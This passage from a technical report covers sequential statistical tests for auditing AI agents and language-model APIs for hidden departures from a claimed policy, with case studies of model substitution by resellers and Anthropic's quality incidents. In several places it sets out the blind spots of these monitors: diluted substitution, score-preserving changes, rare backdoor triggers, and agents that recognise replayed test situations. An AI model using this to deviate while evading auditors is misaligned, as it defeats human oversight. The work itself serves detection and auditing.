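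Counting the orders to A over the whole log has a similar weakness, because the surplus has to be large relative to the chance variation in all the orders, including the honest ones. After a million honest orders, a fixed-length test needs about 375,000 deviating orders, compared with 102,000 if the log starts at the change.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It never lets the running evidence fall below zero:

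Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln[Q(aₜ|sₜ)/P(aₜ|sₜ)]), with W₀ = 0.

The auditor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that W is L minus its lowest value so far. W is also the most evidence the auditor could get by choosing, in hindsight, when the deviation began. Evidence of earlier honest behavior therefore doesn't offset later evidence of deviation.

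But because of the resets, an auditor who watches for long enough will eventually flag even an honest agent. The usual standard is therefore a minimum average number of actions before a false alarm, γ, rather than the probability α that one ever occurs. Setting h to ln γ keeps the average at or above γ. Each time W returns to zero, a new one-sided test begins, and by Ville's inequality the chance that this test ever reaches h is at most e⁻ʰ. On average, at least eʰ = γ tests start before one raises a false alarm, and each lasts at least one action.

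The detection delay is the number of actions between the start of the deviation and the alarm. Gary Lorden proposed in 1971 to judge a detector by its worst average delay, over all possible times of the change and all possible histories before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes his proof that CUSUM is nearly optimal by this standard for large γ, which was the first such result. The delay is then about

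ln γ / D(Q||P),

and no detector with the same γ can do much better. In 1986 George Moustakides strengthened the result. He proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard when both policies are known, at any γ and not only in the limit. Xie and colleagues note that the exact result requires a slight modification of the formula for W.

For slight leans, the approximation greatly overestimates the detection delay at ordinary values of γ. The table shows how CUSUM performs for the 51% agent in the worst case, when the change comes while W is zero.

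| Alarm threshold h (nats) | Average orders before a false alarm (γ) | Average delay in orders | ln γ/D(Q\|\|P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1 million | 22,000 | 69,000 |
| 10 | 110 million | 45,000 | 93,000 |
| 13.8 | 5 billion | 64,000 | 112,000 |

The short delay in the first row comes with a much weaker guarantee than a one-in-a-million false accusation rate. An auditor who averages one false alarm per million orders has about a 10% chance of flagging an honest agent in any 100,000 orders, compared with about 0.002% when the threshold is 13.8 nats.

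An auditor can keep the lifetime limit of one in a million and still catch a late change by dividing the starting money among bets that start at different times. Suppose a new bet starts every 10,000 orders, and the kth bet gets a share of 1/[k(k + 1)]. These shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. If the agent changes after a million orders, the 101st bet starts just then, with about a 10,000th of the money. It needs an extra 9.2 nats to make up for the small stake, and raises the alarm after about 115,000 deviating orders on average. Without new bets, the auditor would wait for more than a million deviating orders.

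Where P is unknown, the auditor has to estimate normal behaviour. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, using examples collected before monitoring starts. Their detectors bet that new text or images will differ from those examples in some particular way, and revise the bet as data arrive. The guarantee on false alarms holds only as the number of examples grows large, but in their experiments 30 were enough. On three real data streams, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the detectors that revised their bets found changes sooner than detectors with fixed bets.

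### Watching many agents at once

An auditor responsible for 100 copies of the supplier agent can run a separate test on each and raise the threshold for wealth from 1/α to 100/α. This keeps the chance of flagging any honest copy at one in a million. The higher threshold requires 4.6 more nats of evidence, so flagging a copy with a 51% lean takes 92,000 orders on average instead of 69,000.

If all the copies run on the same model, they may all have changed together. If they have, multiplying their wealth adds up the evidence, and about 690 orders from each copy are enough. But if only one copy has changed, the wealth for the unchanged copies falls far more than the wealth for the changed copy grows, and the product almost never reaches the threshold. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, prove limits on the average waiting time for both methods.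 They also construct a test that takes about as long as separate tests when few streams deviate and benefits from the combined evidence when many do.

### Testing language models for changed behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a betting test for an auditor who can only send prompts to a model. The auditor sends each prompt to both an approved version of the model and the current one. A scoring program rates each response between 0 and 1, for example by how toxic it is. A small neural network, trained only on the earlier scores, then bets on how the two versions' new scores will differ. If the two versions behave alike, the bets gain nothing on average. At a false accusation rate of 5%, the auditor flags the current model when the wealth from these bets reaches 20 times its starting value. The test does not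 require P or Q in advance, but it can detect only changes that affect the scores.

To simulate harmful changes, the researchers removed the safety training from three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and saved ten versions of each during the process. They tested each version 48 times with up to 2,000 prompts. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that were further away. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the test raised a false alarm in at most one of 24 runs of 4,000 prompts.

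They also ran an ordinary significance test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every batch of 25 prompts. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the models and in none for the third. With 24 runs per model, 8.3% is two runs. If the true rate were 5%, at least two runs would have false alarms about a third of the time. The case against repeated checks therefore rests on the mathematics and on larger experiments such as the one in *Who Drifted*.

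The test can also ignore changes below a chosen size. In a translation audit, the researchers set this tolerance to how much adding worked examples to the prompt changed Llama 3's scores. A different model with much better translations exceeded the tolerance after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. For a pair of larger models, worked examples made a bigger difference, so the tolerance was higher, and the test detected nothing in ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

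These counts assume a 5% false accusation rate, which requires 3.0 nats. A rate of one in a million requires 13.8 nats, so if wealth grew at a steady rate, the audits would need about 4.6 times as many prompts. Richter and colleagues add that the test is not designed to find backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only in response to a rare trigger.

### Choosing the next case from earlier results

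People who evaluate AI systems often have only 10 to 50 test cases and choose each one after seeing the results of the last. Choosing cases this way breaks the assumptions of most significance tests, but a bet on each result remains fair as long as the auditor chooses the case and the stake before seeing that result. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets to search for groups of cases on which a system performs badly.

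The auditor runs two e-processes. In the first, the auditor bets against the claim that the system meets a minimum accuracy on every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. If the minimum is 85% and the auditor bets that the true figure is 62.5%, a wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 2.5 and a right answer multiplies it by 0.74. In the second, the auditor bets against the claim that the search will settle on a failing group. The audit ends when the wealth in either process reaches 20. The system fails if the first process gets there and passes if the second does. Only one of the two claims can be true, so the overall false accusation rate stays at 5%.

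A pass takes longer to declare than a failure, because a search that has found nothing so far may still find a failure. The researchers prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the end of a search period fixed in advance. A pass also applies only to the search that produced it. Auditors who sampled according to a fixed plan often passed systems that had a failing group.

The main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a system that did badly in chemistry. Each version of the audit ran 100 times, with at most 250 questions per run. No version reported a failing group when there wasn't one. The most powerful version used earlier answers to guide its search. It also adjusted its bets as it went and spread them over possible starting times, much like the staggered bets described above. An auditor who knew where the problem was could finish in 15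 to 25 questions.

The researchers then audited a system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. When the researchers set the minimum at 83%, the same method again detected the problem most often and with the fewest notes, except for an auditor who already knew which categories were weak. The method had learned to concentrate on the categories with the lowest accuracy.

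Audits can be this short because the failures are large and the standard of proof is modest. A group with 62.5% accuracy, tested against a minimum of 85%, provides 0.15 nats of evidence per question. The working rule requires 20 questions for a false accusation rate of 5% and 91 for a rate of one in a million.

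## Detecting a departure of unknown kind

The figure of 102,000 orders for the agent that sends 51% of its orders to supplier A assumes that the auditor knows the agent's actual policy. If the auditor can only list the possible departures, the log must be longer, but less than twice as long even with a million candidates. Without a list, the required length grows with the square root of the number of possible actions. An agent that writes text has an enormous number of possible actions, so practical tests reduce each response to a score and miss any departure that leaves the scores unchanged.

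### When the auditor has a list of candidates

Suppose the agent follows either P or one of M other policies, Q₁ to Q_M. In the betting test of the previous section, the auditor can divide the starting money equally among M bets, one for each candidate. Each bet grows by its candidate's likelihood ratio, so the total is

W = (1/M) Σ exp(Lᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the log-likelihood ratio of Qᵢ against P. All the bets are fair if the agent follows P, so Ville's inequality still applies, and the auditor can flag the agent when W reaches 1/α. If the agent follows Qᵢ, the bet on Qᵢ alone brings the total to that level once Lᵢ reaches

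ln(1/α) + ln M.

Not knowing which candidate is right therefore reduces the evidence by at most ln M nats. An auditor who prefers a log of fixed length can test each candidate separately at a false accusation rate of α/M. The table shows both methods when every candidate is as far from P as a 51% lean.

| Candidates (M) | Extra evidence, at most (nats) | Betting test, average orders | Fixed-length test, orders |
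|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 69,000 | 102,000 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 73,000 | 107,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 104,000 | 146,000 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 138,000 | 188,000 |

The row for two candidates applies to the auditor from the start of this report, who suspects a lean but does not know whether it favours A or B. The extra evidence needed is often less than ln M. For example, leans of 51% and 52% towards A require the same count of orders, so adding the larger lean to the list requires no extra evidence. The auditor can also divide the money unequally, as with the staggered bets. If half goes on the most likely candidate, detecting it takes at most 0.7 nats of extra evidence, however many others share the rest.

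The candidates can also form a continuous range. An auditor who doesn't know the size or direction of the lean can spread the money evenly over every possible share of orders for A, from 0 to 100%. After n orders, this auditor's wealth trails a bet on the share that fits best in hindsight by about ½ ln(2n/π) nats, which is 5.5 nats at 94,000 orders. That best-fitting share does about half a nat better than the true share, so the auditor trails a bet on the true share by about 5 nats. The auditor flags the 51% agent after about 94,000 orders on average.

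When a departure can take many forms, betting on a list of them requires a lot of data. Suppose the company has 1,000 equally good suppliers, and the agent claims to pick evenly among them but sends 51% of its orders to a favoured half and 49% to the rest, picking evenly within each half. An auditor who knew the favoured half would face the original problem again, with a divergence of 0.0002 nats per order. But there are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to choose 500 suppliers from 1,000, and the logarithm of that number is 689 nats. Betting on all of them could take 3.5 million orders, while a cruder test needs only about 800,000.

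### When there is no list

The cruder test counts the pairs of orders in the log that went to the same supplier. With k suppliers, any two orders from an honest agent match with probability 1/k. Two orders from a deviating agent match with probability Σq², which exceeds 1/k by Σ(q − 1/k)². Favouring any group of suppliers therefore produces extra matches.

The size of the surplus depends on the total variation distance between the two policies, ε. The differences |q − 1/k| add up to 2ε, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least 4ε²/k. A log of n orders contains about n²/2 pairs, which gives at least 2n²ε²/k extra matches on average. For an honest agent, the number of matches has a standard deviation of about n/√(2k). To make the surplus a given number of standard deviations, the auditor needs a log whose length is proportional to

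√k / ε².

At the error rates used here, the constant is about 2.3 when k is large. The table shows the test applied to agents that favour half of their suppliers, all with ε = 0.01. Pinsker's inequality implies that any departure at this distance has a KL divergence of at least 2ε², or 0.0002 nats, and these agents are almost at that minimum.

| Suppliers (k) | Orders needed, favoured half known | Orders needed, favoured half unknown |
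|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102,000 | 107,000 |
| 100 | 102,000 | 310,000 |
| 10,000 | 102,000 | 2.3 million |
| 1 million | 102,000 | 23 million |

No test can improve on √k/ε² by more than a constant factor. Liam Paninski proved this in 2008 for a claimed policy that picks evenly, and showed that a test based on coincidences (repeated choices) reaches the limit unless ε is very small. As an example of a larger departure, suppose an agent claims to pick evenly among a million suppliers but secretly picks evenly among only half of them. An auditor who knew which half would get 0.69 nats of evidence from each order and could flag the agent after 20. An auditor who doesn't know must rely on repeated suppliers, because any set of different suppliers is as likely to come from an honest agent as from one with a randomly chosen secret half. The deviating agent has only a 1% chance of repeating a supplier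 in 100 orders, and the auditor needs about 11,000 orders to see enough repeats.

Gregory and Paul Valiant later extended the result to any known policy P, even or not. Their result replaces √k with roughly (Σ P(a)^(2/3))^(3/2), where the sum leaves out the most probable action and the rarest actions, up to a total probability of about ε. For an even policy this is still close to √k. For a policy that nearly always chooses among a few actions it is small, even if thousands of others are possible. An auditor who does not know P and has only a sample of honest behaviour for comparison may need more observations. Siu-On Chan and colleagues proved in 2014 that the required sample size is then of order k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or √k/ε², whichever is larger.

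### Why practical tests use scores

For whole texts, k is far too large. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and people often ask for responses of about 250 tokens. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives these figures and puts the number of possible texts for each prompt at the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length, which is about 10¹²⁷⁷. Language is far more predictable than this suggests, and the Valiants' formula accounts for that, but the required sample is still far too large. Even if a model chose between just two equally likely tokens at each position, there would be about 10⁷⁵ possible texts, and the square root of that is about 10³⁷. An auditor counting identical responses would normally find none.

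Tests for language models therefore reduce each response to something simpler, such as a numerical score, and compare those, which replaces an enormous set of possible texts with a manageable set of values. By the data-processing inequality, the scores can carry no more evidence than the responses, and they may carry much less or none. For example, an auditor who records only the price of each order can't detect that the agent prefers one of two suppliers if both charge the same.

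Gao and colleagues describe the choice of score as a trade-off. If a program marks each answer right or wrong, the test detects only changes in accuracy. Comparing every possible substring of two texts can reveal any difference, given enough responses, but such general comparisons may be unlikely to find one in a small sample.

### Comparing samples of text

The paper's own test is somewhere between these extremes. The auditor sends the same set of prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under audit, then measures the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If the two models behave alike, responses from different models should be as similar as responses from the same model. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the sum of the average similarities within each sample minus twice the average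 similarity between the samples.

With this measure of similarity, the discrepancy works out as

Σ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))², over all positions i and tokens v,

where Pᵢ(v) is the probability that the trusted model puts token v at position i. The test thus compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores how the tokens depend on one another. Take the earlier supplier agent that picks evenly at first and then repeats its previous choice 51% of the time. At every position in its list of orders, A and B are equally likely, so the discrepancy is zero and this test would never detect the agent.

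Language models rarely change so neatly. Gao and colleagues asked five open models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts, in five languages, for 50 tokens each. Some altered versions stored the model's parameters with less numerical precision, which saves money. Others added a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that makes the text recognisable later. With ten responses per prompt, or 250 in all, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false accusation rate of 5%. It was much weaker against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. A version of the test that counted only identical responses lost power rapidly as responses got longer, as the growth of k would suggest.

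When a model had been trained further for only one pass over 1,000 examples, the test flagged it more than half the time. This held even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so training on one kind of task had measurably altered responses to another. When the service used a different model altogether, the test always detected the switch, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where the detection rate was about 75%.

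In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 services. With a false positive rate of 5%, it would flag one or two if all 31 were faithful, so most of the 11 probably differed from the model Meta released. Some were further from Meta's version than a different model would have been. Even that does not show intent, because a mistake in the serving software can change responses as much as a deliberate substitution.

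A dishonest provider can recognise prompts that an auditor sends repeatedly. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the service only once. The auditor must have a trusted copy of the model, and uses it to generate many responses to the same prompt locally. The auditor then scores each response by averaging the logarithm of each token's rank in the trusted model's list of likely next tokens, so a response made only of the model's first choices scores zero.

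The auditor next finds where the service's response ranks among the local ones. If both come from the same model and ties are broken at random, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The auditor checks this with the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of evenness. A model that makes odder choices than the original produces too many high ranks, and one that makes safer choices produces too many low ones.

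Zhu and colleagues chose this position-based score because it did best among five candidates, including the plain probability of the response, at separating a model from altered versions of it, such as a copy of Gemma 2 9B with its parameters stored in 4 bits. They report that the rank test detected more altered models than the test by Gao and colleagues for the same number of requests to the service. The alterations included less precise parameters, hidden instructions that disable safety behaviour, further training, and outright replacement of the model.

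A test that reduces each response to a single number will miss some departures. A replacement model that chose different but equally unusual words would pass. A model whose scores rose on half the prompts and fell by a matching amount on the other half could also pass, because the test pools the ranks from all prompts.

### When honest services also differ

Both tests compare a service with one reference version of the model. *API-TAIL*, which tests for diluted services while allowing for differences in honest companies' settings, also needs a copy of the claimed model, but only to score the service's responses.

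*API-TAIL* measures how surprising a response is relative to the average under the claimed model. For each token, the auditor calculates the surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, and subtracts the average surprise over all the tokens the model could have produced at that point. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6 nats, so if the average is 1 nat, the excess is 3.6. The auditor adds up the excess over the response and divides the total by its standard deviation under the model. Scores for responses from the claimed model should then average zero and vary roughly like a standard normal variable.

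The auditor fits the batch's temperature by computing the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero. The auditor then counts the responses that still score above 3 at that temperature.

To set the limit for that count, the researchers generated responses under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, penalties for repeating words, and default instructions. For each configuration, they found the count that an honest batch exceeds at most 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the limit. Allowing for this honest variation reduces detection power. If temperature were the only difference and the scores were exactly normally distributed, two responses above 3 would be enough to flag a batch of 200, instead of six to nine.

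The table gives the detection rates for the main substitute in each of four settings, with 200 requests and 10% of responses from the substitute. Short responses had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Responses | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release | Short | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release | Long | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Smaller relative | Short | 89% |
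| Gemma-4-31B-it | Smaller relative | Long | 100% |

With 400 requests, the rate for short Qwen responses rose to 62%. A batch of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in fees and took two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor.

The researchers also ran adapted versions of the two older tests in the two short-response settings, with the same 200 requests and the same allowance for honest configurations. Neither test ever detected the 10% substitution. A separate trial used the older method of repeated prompts, with ten 50-token responses to each prompt. The test by Gao and colleagues still detected nothing, even when 25% of responses came from another model.

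Its formula explains much of this. Replacing only a fraction ε of the responses multiplies every difference Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v) by ε, and so multiplies the sum of squares by ε². At 10% dilution, the discrepancy is a hundredth of what full replacement would produce. A company that honestly uses a different temperature changes all of its responses, so any limit high enough to clear that company will also clear most diluted services. This failure is consistent with the earlier results because, in those, the whole service ran an altered model and the auditor knew the right settings.

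The newer score's detection rate depends heavily on how the score is computed. Fixing the temperature at 1 instead of fitting it reduced the rate to zero in three of the four settings. Computing the scores from only the 20 most probable tokens at each position reduced the rate for long Qwen responses from 69% to 8%. The tokens that reveal a substitute model often rank low in the claimed model's probabilities, so keeping only the top 20 discards most of the evidence.

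The list of legitimate configurations matters just as much, since a large enough list would clear almost any service. When the list left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of short-response audits. Including them lowered the rate to 3.5%. The test also flagged Qwen at another company, which states openly that it adds its own instructions to every request, in 79% of short-response audits and 99% of long-response audits. The test works as intended in such cases, but an auditor has to decide beforehand whether added instructions count as a departure.

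### What the tests found among resellers

OpenAI, Google and other developers do not sell access to their models in every country, and some researchers find the official prices too high. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer an alternative. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and audited three of them, each selling access to the same eight models.

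The fingerprinting tool LLMmap identifies models by sending questions that different models tend to answer differently. It matched the responses from 11 of the 24 services to a different model from the one advertised. Some results suggest that a cheaper model was substituted. One reseller's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two resellers' GPT-5 looked like a 9-billion-parameter model from another company. But one reseller's GPT-5 mini most resembled the larger GPT-5, a substitution that would not have saved money.

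The researchers then compared the text of ordinary responses using the test by Gao and colleagues, with a false accusation rate of 5%. The test found a difference from the official service in 40 of 66 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about three. The three resellers accounted for 19, 14 and 7 of these differences, out of 22 comparisons each.

The test's result also depended on the prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it detected no difference at any of the three resellers on competition mathematics, but detected one at all three on harmful requests. The fingerprinting tool identified the model correctly every time. Yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was 84% through Google and about 37% through each reseller. An auditor who tested only mathematics would have cleared three services that answered most medical questions wrongly. The researchers point out that such gaps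 show a difference in behaviour but not its cause.

Accuracy can be an equally poor guide. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves to test how easily it could be mistaken for GPT-4o mini. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and GPT-4o mini scored 44.6%. On competition mathematics, they scored 3.3% and 14.4%. If we treat these rates as exact and the answers as independent, each science answer provides about 0.0006 nats and each mathematics answer about 0.07. By the working rule, an auditor who records only whether each answer is right needs about 24,000 science answers or 200 mathematics answers to detect the same substitution.

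To check the tools, the researchers set up six services, three that ran the model they claimed to run and three that ran a known substitute. The test by Gao and colleagues falsely flagged the correct services 4.7% of the time and missed 18.7% of the substitutions, even though every response from the substituted services came from the wrong model. The fingerprinting tool, which uses chosen questions, falsely flagged 3% and missed 5%.

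### Faults that went unnoticed at Anthropic

A service can also depart from its claimed policy by accident. In August and September 2025, three software faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models respond badly. According to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), the longest fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic published a detailed technical account later that month.

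The longest fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which the company had configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company balanced traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

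A second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some people who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious errors. The third fault appeared when a change to the software that picks each token exposed an older error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

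Users began to complain in early August, but at first the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations had not detected the problem.

Anthropic did not publish the probabilities needed to calculate how long a log would have been enough, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose a normal response fails some quality check 10% of the time and a response from a wrong server fails it 30% of the time. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.16%. The divergence is then 0.000014 nats per response, and the working rule gives nearly a million responses. When 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the failure rate is 13.2% and the rule gives about 2,600. Increasing the share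 of affected requests by a factor of 20 therefore reduces the number of responses needed by a factor of nearly 400, as the theory of dilution predicts.

A company that serves millions of people collects a million responses quickly, so the log was long enough to detect even the weaker, early form of the fault. But the assumption that the auditor examines a complete log of what the system really did was false. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, particularly ones that users have not reported. The company relied instead on evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. After the faults, it promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing error would show up.

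Evaluations on those systems would still have needed to be large. With the same illustrative failure rates, 1,000 test questions during the early period would have included about eight misdirected requests and produced between one and two extra failures. That is too few to distinguish from normal variation, because the usual number of failures, 100, varies by about nine between runs. In the worst hour, the same test would have produced about 32 extra failures, which is suspicious but does not meet the one-in-a-million standard.

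The way the evaluations were scored was a further weakness. Anthropic explains that they missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final answer therefore discards much of the evidence in the text. For the stray characters, a single response could be close to conclusive, since an honest model practically never puts a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. A program that looked for such characters would have been enough to detect them without a long log, and the company has since added one to its release process.

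Knowing which server handled each request would also have helped. Suppose 30% of the responses from one group of servers fail the check, when 10% is normal. Each response from that group then provides 0.15 nats of evidence on average, so by the rule, detection takes 90 of them. If the group handles 0.8% of traffic, 90 of its responses arrive within about 11,000 requests. Detecting the same failures in the pooled traffic takes nearly a million requests.

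Some users had a similar advantage without knowing it, because a conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to stay there. The fault was barely diluted for those users, while most others noticed nothing, so the complaints as a whole were contradictory. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on the three kinds of hardware that run Claude, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

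Similar problems appeared again in spring 2026, this time in the software around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April to three changes. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later step, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The third added an instruction for the model to keep its text short, with at most 25 words between tool calls.

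At first, the company again could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The deleted reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle, so tests that ran without a break never triggered the deviation. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop in one test. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, the working rule would require about 5,100 test tasks to establish the drop at a false accusation rate of one in a million, or about 1,100 at a rate of 5%.

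None of the three changes affected the API that developers use to send requests directly to the models. Even an auditor who tested the models thoroughly through that API would have found nothing wrong, although the agent built on them was behaving differently.

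## How auditors can make departures show sooner

An auditor who logs the random number behind every order can catch the agent that sends 51% of its orders to supplier A after about 300 orders, instead of 102,000. The agent's policy is the same in both cases, but logging the random numbers increases the divergence between the records that an honest agent and a deviating one would leave, and that divergence determines how long the auditor has to wait. The auditor can also increase the divergence by choosing the situations the agent faces, or by recording more about how the agent reached each decision.

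### Choosing the situations

By the working rule, an auditor who only watches needs about 2,000 orders to catch the agent that picks evenly except on the largest 1% of its orders, which always go to A. An auditor who suspects the large orders and can submit some needs only 20, because every test order yields the full 0.693 nats. Submitting test orders helps more when the situation is rarer. If the agent favours A on only one order in a million, an auditor who waits needs about 28 million orders, while one who can reproduce the situation still needs 20.

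An auditor can often reproduce a situation easily when the agent runs on a language model, because the situation is mostly text. The auditor can copy it from the log and submit it repeatedly, and each reply is a new sample from the agent's policy. This works only if the agent does not remember earlier replays and cannot tell them from real orders, since either would make the situation different from the one in the log.

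In Wald's sequential test, the auditor decides only when to stop. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) recounts that Herman Chernoff extended the theory in 1959 by letting the experimenter choose each experiment based on the results so far. In an audit, an experiment is a situation the auditor presents to the agent. The best choice can depend on which hypothesis the evidence already favors, as in this example with two kinds of order.

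| Kind of order | Share to A under P | Share to A under Q | D(Q\|\|P) | D(P\|\|Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Large | 99% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

If the results so far suggest that the agent follows Q, the auditor should submit large orders. By the working rule, about 9 large orders provide the 13.8 nats needed to flag the agent, compared with 22 small ones. If the results suggest that the agent is honest, the auditor should switch to small orders, because about 2 of them provide the 3.0 nats needed to clear it, compared with 5 large ones. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973) explains that the experimenter should pick the experiment with the largest KL divergence from the hypothesis that currently looks wrong.

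An auditor with several suspicions has to divide the test orders among them. Let wₛ be the share of test orders that go to situation s, and let Q₁ to Q_M be the suspected policies. If the agent is honest, the evidence against the suspicion that is hardest to rule out grows at a rate of at most

max over w of [ min over i of Σ wₛ D(P(·|s) || Qᵢ(·|s)) ]

nats per test order. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates Chernoff's bound in this form. Suppose there are ten types of order, and the auditor suspects that the agent sends 55% of one type to A, without knowing which. To clear the agent, the auditor must test all ten types equally. Each test order then supplies only 0.0005 nats against any one suspicion, a tenth of the divergence for that type, so reaching 3.0 nats against all ten takes about 6,000 orders. If the results start to point to one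 type, the only explanation left to rule out is that the agent is honest. All further test orders should then go to that type, where each supplies the full 0.005 nats.

In Chernoff's procedure, as described in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012), the experimenter finds the hypothesis that makes all the results so far most probable, then picks the next experiment at random, using the probabilities that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The experimenter repeats this after each result and stops when the leading hypothesis is ahead of every other by a fixed margin. The original proof assumes that every experiment distinguishes every pair of hypotheses at least slightly. Audits often break this assumption, because an agent that departs from its claimed policy on one type of order behaves normally on the other nine. The paper removes the need for the assumption by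 occasionally choosing an experiment with equal probability from all those available.

Chernoff proved that, with a finite number of hypotheses, no procedure does much better as the cost per observation approaches zero. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended the result to infinitely many hypotheses. In his 1973 review, Chernoff acknowledged that the method is weak at the start, when it gives a guess based on a few observations as much weight as one based on many. He cites simulations in which a rival method did better at error rates of about 5%. One of the tasks was to find the single odd coin in a group, which resembles the search for one order type with a lean. Early mistakes should matter less to an auditor who needs a false accusation rate of one in a million, because most of the evidence then comes after the first guesses.

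Chernoff also noted that when experiments differ in cost, the experimenter should compare how much information each gives per unit of cost. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) traces later work on this problem, some of which also counts the cost of switching between experiments. Auditors of language models pay by the token, so comparing information per unit of cost favours very short prompts.

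Choosing which situations to test helps even when the agent deviates in only one rare, unknown situation, as long as the auditor can list the possibilities. Suppose there are a million equally common types of order, and the agent always picks A for exactly one of them. To allow for a million chances of a false alarm, the auditor needs 40 As in a row from that type. An auditor who only watches must wait for about 40 million orders. One who can submit test orders can try one type at a time and drop it at the first B. This takes two orders on average for each of the other types, so the whole search takes about a million test orders on average.

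Such a search is impossible if the auditor cannot list the situations, for example because the trigger could be any phrase in any document. Random test inputs will then include the trigger no sooner than ordinary use does, so the limit described earlier for rare situations still applies.

### Prompts on which two answers tie

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) choose prompts differently because they test only whether the model behind an online service has changed since an earlier date. Retraining or compressing a model usually alters its response to everything slightly, so almost any prompt could reveal the change. They therefore look for prompts on which a slight alteration has the largest effect.

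A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The software divides the scores by the temperature, T, exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to one. If two tokens tie for the highest score and no other comes close, each has a probability of 50%. If a change to the model then raises one of their scores by 0.01, that token's probability rises to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99.99% at a temperature of 0.001. Dividing by 0.001 makes the difference between the scores a thousand times as large.

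The table shows how many responses the working rule requires to detect this change. In the last column, the token whose score the change raised was already ahead of the other token by 1.

| Temperature | D(Q\|\|P) when the tokens tie (nats) | Responses needed when they tie | Responses needed when one is ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000125 | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 11,000 | 65 million |
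| 0.01 | 0.11 | 125 | More than 10⁴⁴ |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 20 | Practically unlimited |

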